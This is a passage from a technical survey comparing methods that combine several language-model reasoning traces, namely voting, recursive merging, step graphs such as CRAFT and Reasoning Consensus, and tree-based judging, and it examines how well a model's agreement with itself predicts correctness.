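A model can also read several traces and write a new solution without a vote. Yoran and colleagues did this in 2023 and, according to Chen and colleagues, improved accuracy on questions that require several facts. Suppose the question is whether the Eiffel Tower or the Brooklyn Bridge opened first. One trace contains only the tower's date, 1889, another contains only the bridge's, 1883, and both end with a guess that the tower opened first. A vote would pick the tower, but a model that reads both traces has both dates and can correctly answer that the bridge did.

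Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, merge solutions over several rounds. The model first writes 16 solutions. In each later round, the software draws 16 random sets of four from the current 16, and the model writes one new solution from each set. The new solutions replace the old ones. After ten rounds, the method returns one of the final 16 at random.

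In one example, the problem is to add up the divisors of 9! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 9) that end in 1. All four candidate solutions excluded multiples of 5, but only one also included the observation that even numbers cannot end in 1. The merged solution used this observation, which left ten divisors to check. It listed them in a table, which none of the candidates had done. The divisors ending in 1 were 1, 21 and 81, which add up to 103.

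The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. LiveCodeBench contains 1,055 programming problems, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The vote uses 160 solutions, the same total as 16 solutions at each of ten steps.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
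| One solution, revised repeatedly | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| One merge of four solutions | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Majority vote among 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | not possible | 48.2 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

A single merge was much less accurate than the vote on AIME, but it used only four solutions. Repeated merges beat the vote by about one and a half problems out of 30 on AIME and by about four on HMMT. The vote was slightly ahead on SuperGPQA, where answers come from a fixed list. The comparison is not quite equal, since each merge must also read four earlier solutions, and the rounds must run one after another, while a vote can collect all its samples at once.

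Venkatraman and colleagues attribute the gains to good solutions spreading through the group. Over the rounds, average accuracy rose towards the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 solutions was correct. A larger group raises this limit but needs more rounds, or larger sets, to approach it. On programming problems the limit fell by 6 to 8 percent, so merging must have lost some correct solutions.

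The method also works with stronger models. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8 to 59.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

### Following the majority or judging the candidates

A merging model may succeed by adopting the most common answer or by working out which candidate is right. The prompt in Recursive Self-Aggregation calls for the second approach, warning that candidates may be wrong and instructing the model to choose the correct path if they disagree. But overall accuracy does not show whether a model does this, because the most common answer is usually right. A better test measures accuracy separately on questions where the majority is right and questions where only a minority is right.

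*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges on GSM8K. An ordinary model acting as judge kept 89.6 percent of correct majority answers but recovered only 6.7 percent of correct minority answers, so it did worse than a majority vote unless the minority was right more often than the majority. A model that saw the candidates and solved the problem again recovered 34.7 percent of correct minority answers but kept only 76.9 percent of correct majority answers. The paper's own judge, which compares short passages where traces diverge and is trained partly on cases where the majority is wrong, recovered 65.4 percent and kept 97.3 percent.

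Correct majorities are so common that losing even a small share of them means losing many correct answers. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the majority vote was right in 72.2 percent of cases, and in another 11.4 percent it was wrong but the samples contained a correct answer. The table combines these shares with the rates at which three methods recovered the missed answers and kept the correct ones. The last column is an estimate, because the rates are averages over three tests.

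| Method | Missed answers recovered | Correct majorities kept | Approximate net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval votes by three models on each candidate | 40.0% | 89.1% | −3 points |
| Answer of the most self-consistent model | 11.2% | 96.4% | −1 point |
| Method of Lee and colleagues | 53.6% | 98.4% | +5 points |

Lee and colleagues avoid most of the losses by skipping judging when the models' most common answers agree. Otherwise, each model chooses among candidate answers written in uniform prose. If the choices differ, each model chooses again, with the main rival to its choice shown twice. An answer wins if most models support it the second time and at least one of them chose it both times. The repetition serves as a test because it makes models abandon wrong choices more often than correct ones.

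Minority answers are correct too often to ignore, but they need further evidence before being accepted. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studied debates on 1,754 questions and found two-to-one splits on 686 of them. The outvoted answer was correct in 175 of those splits, or about a quarter.

Judges are also least reliable on the questions where recovering a minority answer would help most. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had models rank candidate explanations for 15,336 questions. On the questions where the generating model was least often right, the judge's AUROC was below 0.5, meaning it usually ranked wrong explanations above correct ones. Reliability rose steeply as correct answers became more common. The same pattern appeared when every set contained exactly two correct and six wrong candidates, so the number of correct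 candidates shown does not explain it. Questions that a model rarely solves also tend to produce wrong explanations that are hard to tell from correct ones.

Ji and colleagues still gained accuracy by combining the vote counts with the judge's ranking. On 81,390 fixed sets of candidates, rules that used both were right about 70.9 percent of the time, against 63.8 percent for a majority vote. Discussion helped much less: on 2,450 medical questions, a committee of five whose members reviewed one another's answers scored 42.2 percent, against 41.1 percent for a vote, and used more than twice as many tokens. When the most common initial answer was wrong and a correct one was present, the committee still reported the most common wrong answer 73 percent of the time.

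Training can improve a model's judgement. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (*The Majority is not always right*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-1.7B to merge eight solutions, rewarding it for a correct final answer. The training sets differed in how often the majority answer was right. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
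| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Merging, no training | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Trained only on sets with a wrong majority | 64.2 | 46.1 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
| Trained on all sets | 66.2 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 28.9 |
| Trained on two sets with a wrong majority for each with a right one | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |

The balanced mix worked best, perhaps because a model trained only on sets with wrong majorities is never rewarded for choosing the most common answer, while one trained on all sets usually is. The trained model improved on voting most when the leading answer had few votes, and the two were about equally accurate when it had many.

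Zhao and colleagues also print two of the trained model's solutions. In one, only one of eight candidates was correct, and the model adopted its answer. In the other, all eight were wrong. The model calculated the correct answer, 510, then noticed that no candidate agreed and considered switching to 508 before keeping its own result. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes both kinds of success in long tasks that AI agents attempted several times in parallel. These examples show that merging models can overrule a majority, but not how often they do so correctly.

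Weak candidates can also limit a merging model's accuracy. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the eight solutions without long reasoning, voting scored 18.1 percent on AIME 2024 and the trained merging model scored 30.0 percent. Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.9 percent there when it solved each problem alone with long reasoning. In the main experiments, solutions with long reasoning took about 10,000 tokens each, while the merging model wrote about 3,000, so it may have relied on the candidates instead of working through the problem itself.

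## Building one line of reasoning from steps that recur

Voting on final answers doesn't check the reasoning behind them, and a trace can reach the correct answer despite bad steps. In one of two examples from Ling and colleagues, the model has to judge the claim that a ship, the TS Leda, was not Norwegian. The given facts include that she was. The model also misreads another fact, that some quiet and seaworthy ships have steam turbine engines, as covering all such ships, and concludes that the Leda has them. The next step builds on this mistake. The final answer is still correct because the model then returns to the fact about nationality, and the answer doesn't depend on the engines.

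The problem in the other example is to find the largest two-digit number N for which reversing the digits of N, 4N and 5N gives a prime each time. Every N from 80 to 99 fails because 5N lies between 400 and 495, so its reversal ends in 4. The trace states early on that a prime can't end in 4, but then checks 19 of these numbers one by one before it reaches the answer, 79. Each step is correct, but most are unnecessary. Other traces leave out steps that the argument needs. Both flaws matter to anyone who reads the reasoning, and to developers who train another model on it.

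Ling and colleagues first tried simply telling the model the correct answer. Four small commercial models looked for errors that a benchmark's makers had planted in mathematics solutions. Knowing the final answer made a significant difference in one of 12 comparisons, and that difference was tiny. When the models wrote their own reasoning for GSM8K problems, knowing the answer slightly lowered the reasoning's scores on automatic quality measures. The team concluded that flawed steps come from how a trace is put together, not from doubt about the answer. The evidence is indirect, since finding a planted error is a different task from avoiding errors while reasoning.

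The alternative applies the idea behind voting to individual steps, since sound steps should recur across independent traces and flawed ones should vary.

### Why agreement on steps could help

Suppose a solution needs eight steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. A whole trace is then right 66 percent of the time, and at least three of five traces are right 79 percent of the time. If a program could instead take a majority vote across the five traces at each step, all eight steps would be right 99 percent of the time.

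A method cannot build one line of reasoning from the recurring steps of finished traces, because an error changes everything after it. If a trace gets step 3 wrong, its later steps use a wrong number and no longer match those of the other traces. By the last step, the share of traces that agree is the same as in an ordinary vote on the final answer. To benefit from agreement on the early steps, a method has to return to them and regenerate the rest of the solution. The traces must also take similar routes, or few steps will recur.

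### From five traces to one

CRAFT, the method of Ling and colleagues, writes a new trace from the steps that five traces share. It samples the five at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.0 and then looks for consensus terms, the words that are typical of the solutions as a group. A word qualifies if it appears in at least 30 percent of all the steps and scores above 0.01 on this measure:

score(w) = (average share of a trace's words that are w) × log(1 / share of steps that contain w)

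If "eggs" makes up 8 percent of the words and appears in 60 percent of the steps, it scores about 0.04 and qualifies. A word that appears in every step scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

The program then compares each step with the consensus terms by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in either. It removes any step whose result is more than one standard deviation below the average for all five traces. Because the filter compares only vocabulary, it keeps wrong steps that use the usual words and may remove correct steps that use unusual ones.

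Next, a language model converts each trace into a graph, in which the steps are points and a link runs from one step to another that uses its result. Each link gets a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 0.7 × (the model's confidence in the link) + 0.3 × (word overlap of the two steps)

The program merges the five graphs into one consensus graph and averages each link's weight over all five traces, counting zero for any trace that lacks the link. It drops links that average less than 0.3, then drops any step that has no links left. The table shows what a link needs to meet this cutoff.

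| Traces that contain the link | Highest possible average | Weight needed in each of those traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Cannot pass |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

A link that appears in only one trace always fails, even if it is sound. A link in two traces passes only if its weights in those traces average at least 0.75. Confidence contributes at most 0.7 to a weight, so the linked steps must also share some words. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a word overlap of 0.2 give a weight of 0.69. If two traces contain the link with that weight, its average over all the traces is 0.28 and it fails. If three do, the average is 0.41 and it passes.

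Finally, CRAFT sorts the surviving steps into a topological order, in which each step comes after the steps it depends on. No such order exists if the links form a loop, so the program first breaks each loop at its weakest link. The model then writes the steps one at a time, each from a prompt containing the problem, the step from the graph, and the finished steps it depends on. The procedure takes about 18 model calls per problem: five to write the traces, five to build the graphs, and about eight to write the new trace.

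Across eight runs, the vocabulary filter removed 4 to 11 percent of the steps, and filtering by the graph's links removed 35 to 70 percent of the rest. CRAFT's traces are therefore short. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, they averaged 7.2 steps, while ordinary traces from the small model GPT-5.4-nano averaged 40.4.

### How much of the gain comes from agreement

Ling and colleagues tested CRAFT on about 500 problems from each of four sets. FLD and ProofWriter ask whether given facts and rules prove or disprove a statement. FLD's facts are nonsense sentences, so general knowledge doesn't help. The other two are Omni-MATH and the text-only mathematics problems in OlympiadBench. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are from a separate experiment that also ran CRAFT with only one trace.

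| Model and test | One ordinary trace | Vote among ten | CRAFT | CRAFT, second experiment | CRAFT with one trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 77.0 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, ProofWriter | 84.6 | 87.0 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Omni-MATH | 33.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, OlympiadBench | 44.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 60.6 | 58.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
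| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, ProofWriter | 61.0 | 61.0 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Omni-MATH | 45.1 | 55.1 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, OlympiadBench | 61.6 | 63.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 | 73.8 |

CRAFT beat all 12 other methods in seven of the eight settings. Its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant in five of them.

The last column casts doubt on the idea that the gains come from consensus. A single trace has no others to agree with, yet with one trace CRAFT lost at most 6.1 points and did slightly better on one test. The one-trace version also beat a vote among ten traces in five settings and equalled it in a sixth. With Gemini on OlympiadBench, it scored 73.8 percent against 63.8 for the vote. These figures come from separate experiments, and the two results for full CRAFT differ by up to 3.3 points, so small gaps mean little. But on average,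 CRAFT with one trace was 12 points more accurate than an ordinary trace, and the other four traces added 2.4 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from breaking a solution into linked steps and rewriting it with one call per step.

A version with five traces but no graph supports the same conclusion. With GPT-5.4-nano, it scored 45.3 and 55.3 percent on the two mathematics tests, below the version with a graph and only one trace. FLD is the exception, because rewriting one trace hardly changed accuracy there, and for GPT-5.4-nano the other four traces accounted for about three-quarters of the gain.

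Some settings also include an extra pass after the new trace is complete. On ProofWriter, the model tries to prove the statement from the rules and corrects its conclusion if the proof attempt disagrees with it. On mathematics with Gemini, if the five traces split between two answers, one more call decides between them. Both passes check the answer directly rather than relying on agreement about steps. ProofWriter has two equally common answers, so Gemini's 61.0 percent is not far above guessing, and a vote did not improve it. The extra proof attempt may account for much of the rise to 86.6 percent. The tie-breaking call can't explain the mathematics results with one trace, because a single trace gives only one answer.

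Some of the rival methods did suspiciously badly. Universal Self-Consistency, in which the model picks the most consistent of several responses, almost matched voting when its inventors tested it. Here it scored below a single ordinary trace in all eight settings, and with Gemini on OlympiadBench it scored 29.4 percent against the single trace's 61.6. Picking one of the ten traces at random should do about as well as a single trace, so something probably went wrong in this implementation. Recursive Self-Aggregation, which merges solutions over several rounds, also scored below a single trace in four settings. The comparison with plain voting is therefore more informative than the comparisons with these two methods.

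Ling and colleagues also used automatic measures to compare the text of CRAFT's traces with that of ordinary ones. CRAFT's traces scored higher in all eight settings on grammar, fluency, how closely the steps match the problem, and how well they avoid contradicting it. None of these measures tests whether each step follows from the ones before it, which is where the trace about the Leda went wrong.

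### Counting support for each step

CRAFT discards steps with little support, while *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps every step and shows readers how many traces contain it. Four small open models write three traces each. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, splits every trace into facts taken from the question, plans, inferences and a conclusion, and lists the premises of each step. The method then groups steps with similar embeddings from different traces, and the larger model checks that the steps in each group make the same claim.

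Every group c, which stands for one step, then receives a weight:

W(c) = α(c) · max_h φ(h)

Here α(c) is the share of traces that contain the step. Different traces may derive it from different sets of premises, and h runs over these sets. The strength φ(h) of a set is the average weight of its premises. A fact taken from the question has no premises, so its weight is α(c). In the paper's example, 8 of 12 traces contain a step and derive it from two sets of premises, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, so the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

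Final answers are the last points in the graph. For an answer, α is its share of the votes, so its weight is that share times the strength of its best support. The method returns the answer with the highest weight. If all answers had equal support, this would be a majority vote. But if one answer has 7 of 12 votes and support of 0.30, and another has 5 votes and support of 0.45, their weights are 0.175 and 0.188, so the method returns the second.

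If one answer has nine votes and another has three, the second needs more than three times the support of the first to win. This is unlikely, because the steps that lead to a rare answer appear mostly in the few traces that give it. Consistent with this, Parulekar and colleagues found that their method almost never overturned a clear majority.

### What the weights changed

The team tested the method, also called Reasoning Consensus, on 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks in tax law, science, medicine, stories and formal logic, and repeated the test three times with new traces. Reasoning Consensus answered 69.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 69.0 percent for a majority vote among the same 12 traces. Two methods in which models read one another's answers scored 69.5 and 70.3 percent. Reasoning Consensus used 65,100 tokens per question, 4.1 times as many as the vote. Extracting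 the steps took half of the tokens, and matching them took another quarter.

Of the 4,857 results, the weights corrected 110 wrong votes and made 91 right ones wrong, a net gain of 19 answers that chance could easily produce. On the questions about law, science and medicine, the method made 58 corrections and 33 new errors, a statistically significant difference. But the three rounds use the same questions, so the results are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the significance level indicates.

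The gain came from ties. In the 257 cases where the vote was tied, weighting the votes gave the right answer 49.4 percent of the time, against 40.9 percent for a random draw. The difference is about 22 answers, more than the net gain. On one tied question from SARA, a set of tax-law cases, the 12 traces split six to six. Both groups started from the same facts, which 10 to 12 traces stated. The correct traces applied the right tax bracket, while the other group miscalculated 28 percent of $33,217, a step found in only two traces.

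However, breaking ties at random is a weak baseline. Sampling a thirteenth trace would use about 1,300 tokens, compared with roughly 49,000 for the graph, and would break many of the same ties, though perhaps less accurately.

Parulekar and colleagues found that in the cases the weights corrected, traces with the right answer shared more steps with one another than traces with the leading wrong answer did. In the cases the weights spoiled, the reverse was true. Tax law suits the method because sound arguments cite the same provisions. Pairs of correct traces there shared about 35 percent of their steps, compared with 18 to 26 percent on the story questions, where several lines of evidence can lead to one answer.

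The method can fail when correct arguments vary, as it did on the logic questions, which can be answered true, false or uncertain. It did worse than voting on only one group, the questions whose correct answer was "uncertain", where it introduced nine errors and corrected one. There are many ways to explain why a conclusion doesn't follow, so the steps in these explanations match less often, and a definite answer with a standard derivation gets more support.

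### Reading the graph

The graph did not raise accuracy by much, so its value depends mainly on what readers can learn from it. The program can trace back from any answer through the best-supported premises and print them as a short explanation. Parulekar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare this explanation with a randomly chosen one from the same graph that led to the same answer. After adjusting for the judge's preference for longer text, they estimated that it would choose the best-supported explanation 61 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. This preference was modest overall and strongest on the medical questions, at 69 percent. The judge compared the explanations without knowing whether the answer was correct.

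They also ran a study in which 18 graduate students each worked through six questions, two in each of three formats: the 12 traces with a vote count, a transcript of a debate among models, and the graph's explanations for the majority answer and the main competing answer. The students identified the main point behind the majority answer and the step where the two sides diverged.

| Format | Correct identifications | Median time per question | Median effort (1 to 5) |
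|---|---|---|---|
| Traces and vote count | 82% | 5.1 minutes | 4 |
| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes | 3 |
| Graph | 82% | 3.4 minutes | 2.5 |

Fourteen of the 18 students preferred the graph for future use. They were faster with it but no more accurate, and with so few people the difference in time fell just short of statistical significance. Half of the majority answers were wrong, but the students did not have to judge whether an answer was right, which matters most in practice. The results therefore do not establish that support counts help people catch errors.

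### Choosing one trace from the graph

A graph can also be used to rank complete solutions. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Lian and Li, 2025) describes a version called MGRS. The model solves a problem in two deliberately different ways, four times each. It checks the traces for errors, compares their results and revises the steps where they disagree. MGRS then merges similar steps into a graph and gives each step an estimated probability of success, W.

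If a step follows from one earlier step, its cumulative probability is W times that of the earlier step. If several traces reach it by different routes, the formula is

P(step) = W × [1 − Π_k (1 − P_k)]

where P_k is the cumulative probability of route k. Suppose that a step has a W of 0.9 and that two routes lead to it, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The chance that both routes fail is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the step gets 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.85. With only the first route, it would get 0.72. MGRS returns the answer with the highest cumulative probability, together with the best path to it.

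The formula treats the routes as independent. If both rest on the same misreading of the question, they fail together, and the second route should add nothing.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, MGRS averaged 82.9 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 75.5 for a vote among five traces. Its largest lead was on HotpotQA, where it scored 83.5 against 66.2. The vote used fewer traces and did not revise them, so these margins do not isolate the effect of the graph. In a separate experiment that comes closer to isolating it, removing the graph lowered the score by 1.5 points on a set of logic puzzles and by 1.1 on a knowledge test, about as much as removing the checks or the probability estimates did. The paper's figures also need some caution, because it reports o3-mini's score on MATH as 98.2 percent in its table and 93.2 in its text.

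Yang, Lian and Li also applied the idea of several routes to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. MGRS searches forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24, and stops when the two searches meet. Given 1, 3, 5 and 8, the forward search might compute 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, which leaves 3 and 8, while the backward search lists 3 × 8 as one way to make 24. With the small model Mistral-7B, MGRS solved all 95 test puzzles in 0.9 hours, while a forward-only search solved 93.7 percent in 12.2 hours. Here the agreement mainly saves time, since simple arithmetic can confirm any solution.

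### Checking where traces part

Steps that all traces share can't explain why the answers differ, so counting is unnecessary there. AgentAuditor, the trained judge from the previous section, builds on this observation. It recovered about two-thirds of the correct minority answers on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues, who developed it, are a different team from the one behind MGRS.

The program splits each trace into steps and adds the traces to a tree one at a time. Starting at the root, it compares a trace's next step with the steps that already follow the current point. If one is similar enough, the trace joins that branch. Otherwise, the trace starts a new one. At each fork, the judge receives the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps on each branch. It compares the branches for errors of fact, logic and arithmetic, unsupported assumptions, and violations of the problem's conditions,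 then chooses one and moves on to the next fork. The program can keep more than one branch so that one bad choice does not rule out the correct answer.

In one problem about pizzas, one branch mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another counted a person named Kate, who was not in the question. Both branches read smoothly, and most of the traces ended in a wrong answer. The errors became visible when the judge compared the few steps where the branches differed.

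Short comparisons also use fewer tokens. AgentAuditor used an average of 973 tokens per question to choose an answer, while a judge that read whole traces used 1,762. In four systems where several models work together, replacing the final majority vote with AgentAuditor raised accuracy by about three points on average. The gain was smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where there were few errors left to correct.

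A tree matches steps only up to the first difference. Two correct solutions that subtract the same amounts in different orders split at the first step and never rejoin, so the judge has to choose between two sound branches. The graphs in CRAFT and Reasoning Consensus can match such steps wherever they occur. AgentAuditor's judge also examines only the steps where the tree forks, so it never checks a mistake that every trace makes.

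### What a step count cannot show

A wrong step can look reliable because it recurs across traces. In a medical question about a birth defect, Reasoning Consensus gave the correct answer, gastroschisis, but its explanation included a step, found in six of the 12 traces, that called the defect an omphalocele, which is a different defect of the abdominal wall. Ling and colleagues also warn that on hard problems, where many traces share the same faulty pattern, consensus can strengthen an error. Steps that copy a fact from the question get high counts most easily, but those counts are weak evidence that the argument built on them is sound.

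Correct reasoning can also appear in only a minority of traces. One SARA question depends on whether Alice counts as Bob's relative under a rule that covers the children of a taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight traces put Alice in the taxpayer's place and answered no. The other four recognised that Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother, so the rule applies with Bob as the taxpayer. Four traces stated this decisive step and three stated the corresponding step for the wrong answer, but the wrong answer still had the higher weight because more traces voted for it. The correct argument remains in the graph, where someone could find it. When Reasoning Consensus and the vote were both wrong, at least one trace had the correct answer 80 percent of the time.

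CRAFT would remove an idea that only one trace contains. In the divisor problem from the previous section, only one of four candidate solutions contained the observation about even numbers. With four traces, a link that appears once can average at most 0.25, so CRAFT's cutoff would have excluded the observation.

Every count also depends on deciding which steps are the same. Steps can be worded alike but make different claims, such as the same calculation with different numbers. When Parulekar and colleagues grouped steps by embeddings alone, without the larger model's check, accuracy fell from 69.9 to 67.5 percent, below the 68.9 percent of a plain vote on the same traces. Accuracy also fell below the vote, to 68.3 percent, when they used the smaller Qwen3-8B to extract and match the steps. Matching errors can therefore lower accuracy by more than the method raises it over a plain vote.

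Even the full version makes such errors. The 18 students judged samples of its work and agreed that the steps made the same claim in 83 percent of the pairs it had merged, so about one merged pair in six may inflate a count. They found 64 percent of the extracted steps fully supported by the original trace and another 32 percent partly supported.

CRAFT has the same weakness, since it can average a link's weight only if the model describes the same step in the same way in each graph. Ling and colleagues tested the graph-building model on 500 proofs with known links and found that three sizes of GPT-5.4 did about equally well. But each proof was a single clean text, so the test did not measure whether the model identifies the same step when it is worded differently.

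Parulekar and colleagues propose verifying the steps with the most support, either by having a model check each one against the question and its premises or by running its arithmetic as code. The graph could then show verified support separately from the number of traces that repeat a step.

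## How well one model's agreement with itself predicts correctness

The methods so far use agreement to choose an answer or a step. A user may also treat a high agreement rate as a reason to accept the winning answer without checking it. In the invented tally for the problem about Janet's ducks, voting picked the right answer although only 40 percent of the traces gave it, so a user who trusted only high agreement would have rejected it. When a model makes the same mistake on a question nearly every time, the agreement rate is close to 100 percent even though the answer is wrong.

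### Ranking, calibration and selective answering

Suppose a model answers six questions, with ten traces for each.

| Question | Agreement rate | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | Right |
| B | 90% | Right |
| C | 90% | Wrong |
| D | 70% | Right |
| E | 50% | Wrong |
| F | 40% | Wrong |

AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The three right and three wrong answers form nine pairs. A scores higher than all three wrong answers, B scores higher than two and ties with C, and D scores higher than two. The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.83.

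A score is calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, groups answers with similar scores and averages the gaps between each group's average score and its accuracy. In the example, A, B and C have an average agreement rate of 93 percent and an accuracy of 67 percent, while D, E and F have an average agreement rate of 53 percent and an accuracy of 33 percent. The average gap is 23 points. Halving every agreement rate would reduce the calibration error to 13 points but leave the AUROC at 0.83. A score can therefore rank answers well and still be a poor estimate of the chance that each one is right.

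In selective answering, the software returns an answer only if its score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. With a threshold of 90 percent, it answers A, B and C out of the six questions, so coverage is 50 percent and accuracy rises from 50 to 67 percent. The user gets two right answers instead of three, because the software withholds one right answer and doesn't correct the wrong ones it withholds. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison in which consistency among samples generally worked better as a score than the model's own probabilities.

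Agreement can rank answers well even when drawing extra samples does not improve them. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 30 household tasks in a text game. With one action per step, it completed 11. Three methods that drew extra samples completed the same 11 and used 2.5 to 4.6 times as many model calls. Yet agreement during a task separated completed from failed tasks with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99.

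### GPT-4.1 on graduate science and competition mathematics

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three students on a graduate computer science course collected the samples, drawing 50 per question at temperature 1 on questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Each student compared two conditions on the same questions: nano against mini, mini with and without a prompt to reason in steps, or mini against GPT-4.1.

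For each of the 12 combinations of condition and test, Ding calculated the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right. A correlation of 0 means that right answers have no more agreement than wrong ones. All 12 correlations were positive, and they tended to be higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38).

The table shows four of the GPQA conditions. A run is one student's 50 samples on one question.

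| Model and prompt | Average agreement rate | Votes that were right | Rank correlation | Runs with at least 80% agreement | Wrong votes among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in steps | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

Accepting GPT-4.1 answers with at least 80 percent agreement keeps 77 percent of them and raises accuracy only from 48 to 52 percent. The same threshold raises the accuracy of mini with step-by-step reasoning from 58 to 72 percent. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but it was no more accurate than mini and had the worst calibration error of all the conditions, at 41 points.

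The GPT-4.1 figure is limited evidence about reasoning traces, because only one of the six GPQA conditions asked for step-by-step reasoning, and that condition did not include GPT-4.1. Many of GPT-4.1's samples may have been short direct answers, which have fewer points at which to diverge. In runs by the same students, Mini's share of wrong answers at high agreement was 39 percent without the reasoning prompt and 28 percent with it.

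Many of the errors recurred in every run. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got at least 80 percent agreement while at most 30 percent of the samples were right, even though the students had written their own prompts. On AIME, high-agreement errors were often spread over different wrong answers.

Some of the agreement on GPQA reflects an option's position rather than its content. Ding took 48 questions and drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and in each of two random orders. Shuffling lowered mini's accuracy from 50 to 29 percent and GPT-4.1's from 46 to 39 percent. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35 percent of mini's questions and 56 percent of GPT-4.1's. Both models chose option D about 15 percent of the time regardless of its text, compared with 25 percent for an even spread. The drops in accuracy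 are uncertain with only 48 questions, but a model that leans towards one position will produce agreement unrelated to the science.

Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each. Opus 4.7, the largest, had an average agreement rate of 94 percent and reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions. Of those high-agreement answers, 36 percent were wrong, compared with 20 percent for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and 43 percent for the small Haiku 4.5. Opus was right on 58 percent of all questions and Sonnet on 63 percent, a difference of about two questions. These results support the claim that a larger model can agree with itself more without being more accurate, but not that it is less accurate. Ding could not control the sampling temperature for these models.

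The students may also have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison between mini and GPT-4.1 with fixed versions from April 2025, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more (89 against 82 percent) and both models were 48 percent accurate, but the differences in rank correlation and calibration were too small to distinguish from chance. Some GPQA questions also seem to have a wrong official answer, so a correct unanimous vote on those questions is scored as a confident error. The GPT-4.1 models were not trained for long reasoning as later models were, so a current model may do much better than 48 percent on these questions.

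Agreement was more useful for saving computation. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Passing low-agreement questions to a larger model gave at most 36 percent accuracy, compared with 40 percent when mini answered every question, because the larger model was no better on the hard questions it received. Ding also tried two alternatives to agreement on 50 GPQA questions, the model's stated confidence and the probability it gives to its answer being true. Both had lower rank correlations than agreement (0.21 and 0.19 against 0.31), though the differences were within the noise.

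### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that resampling cannot reveal. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. This definition excludes many errors with high agreement, because an answer with a probability of 90 percent appears in all 15 samples only about a fifth of the time.

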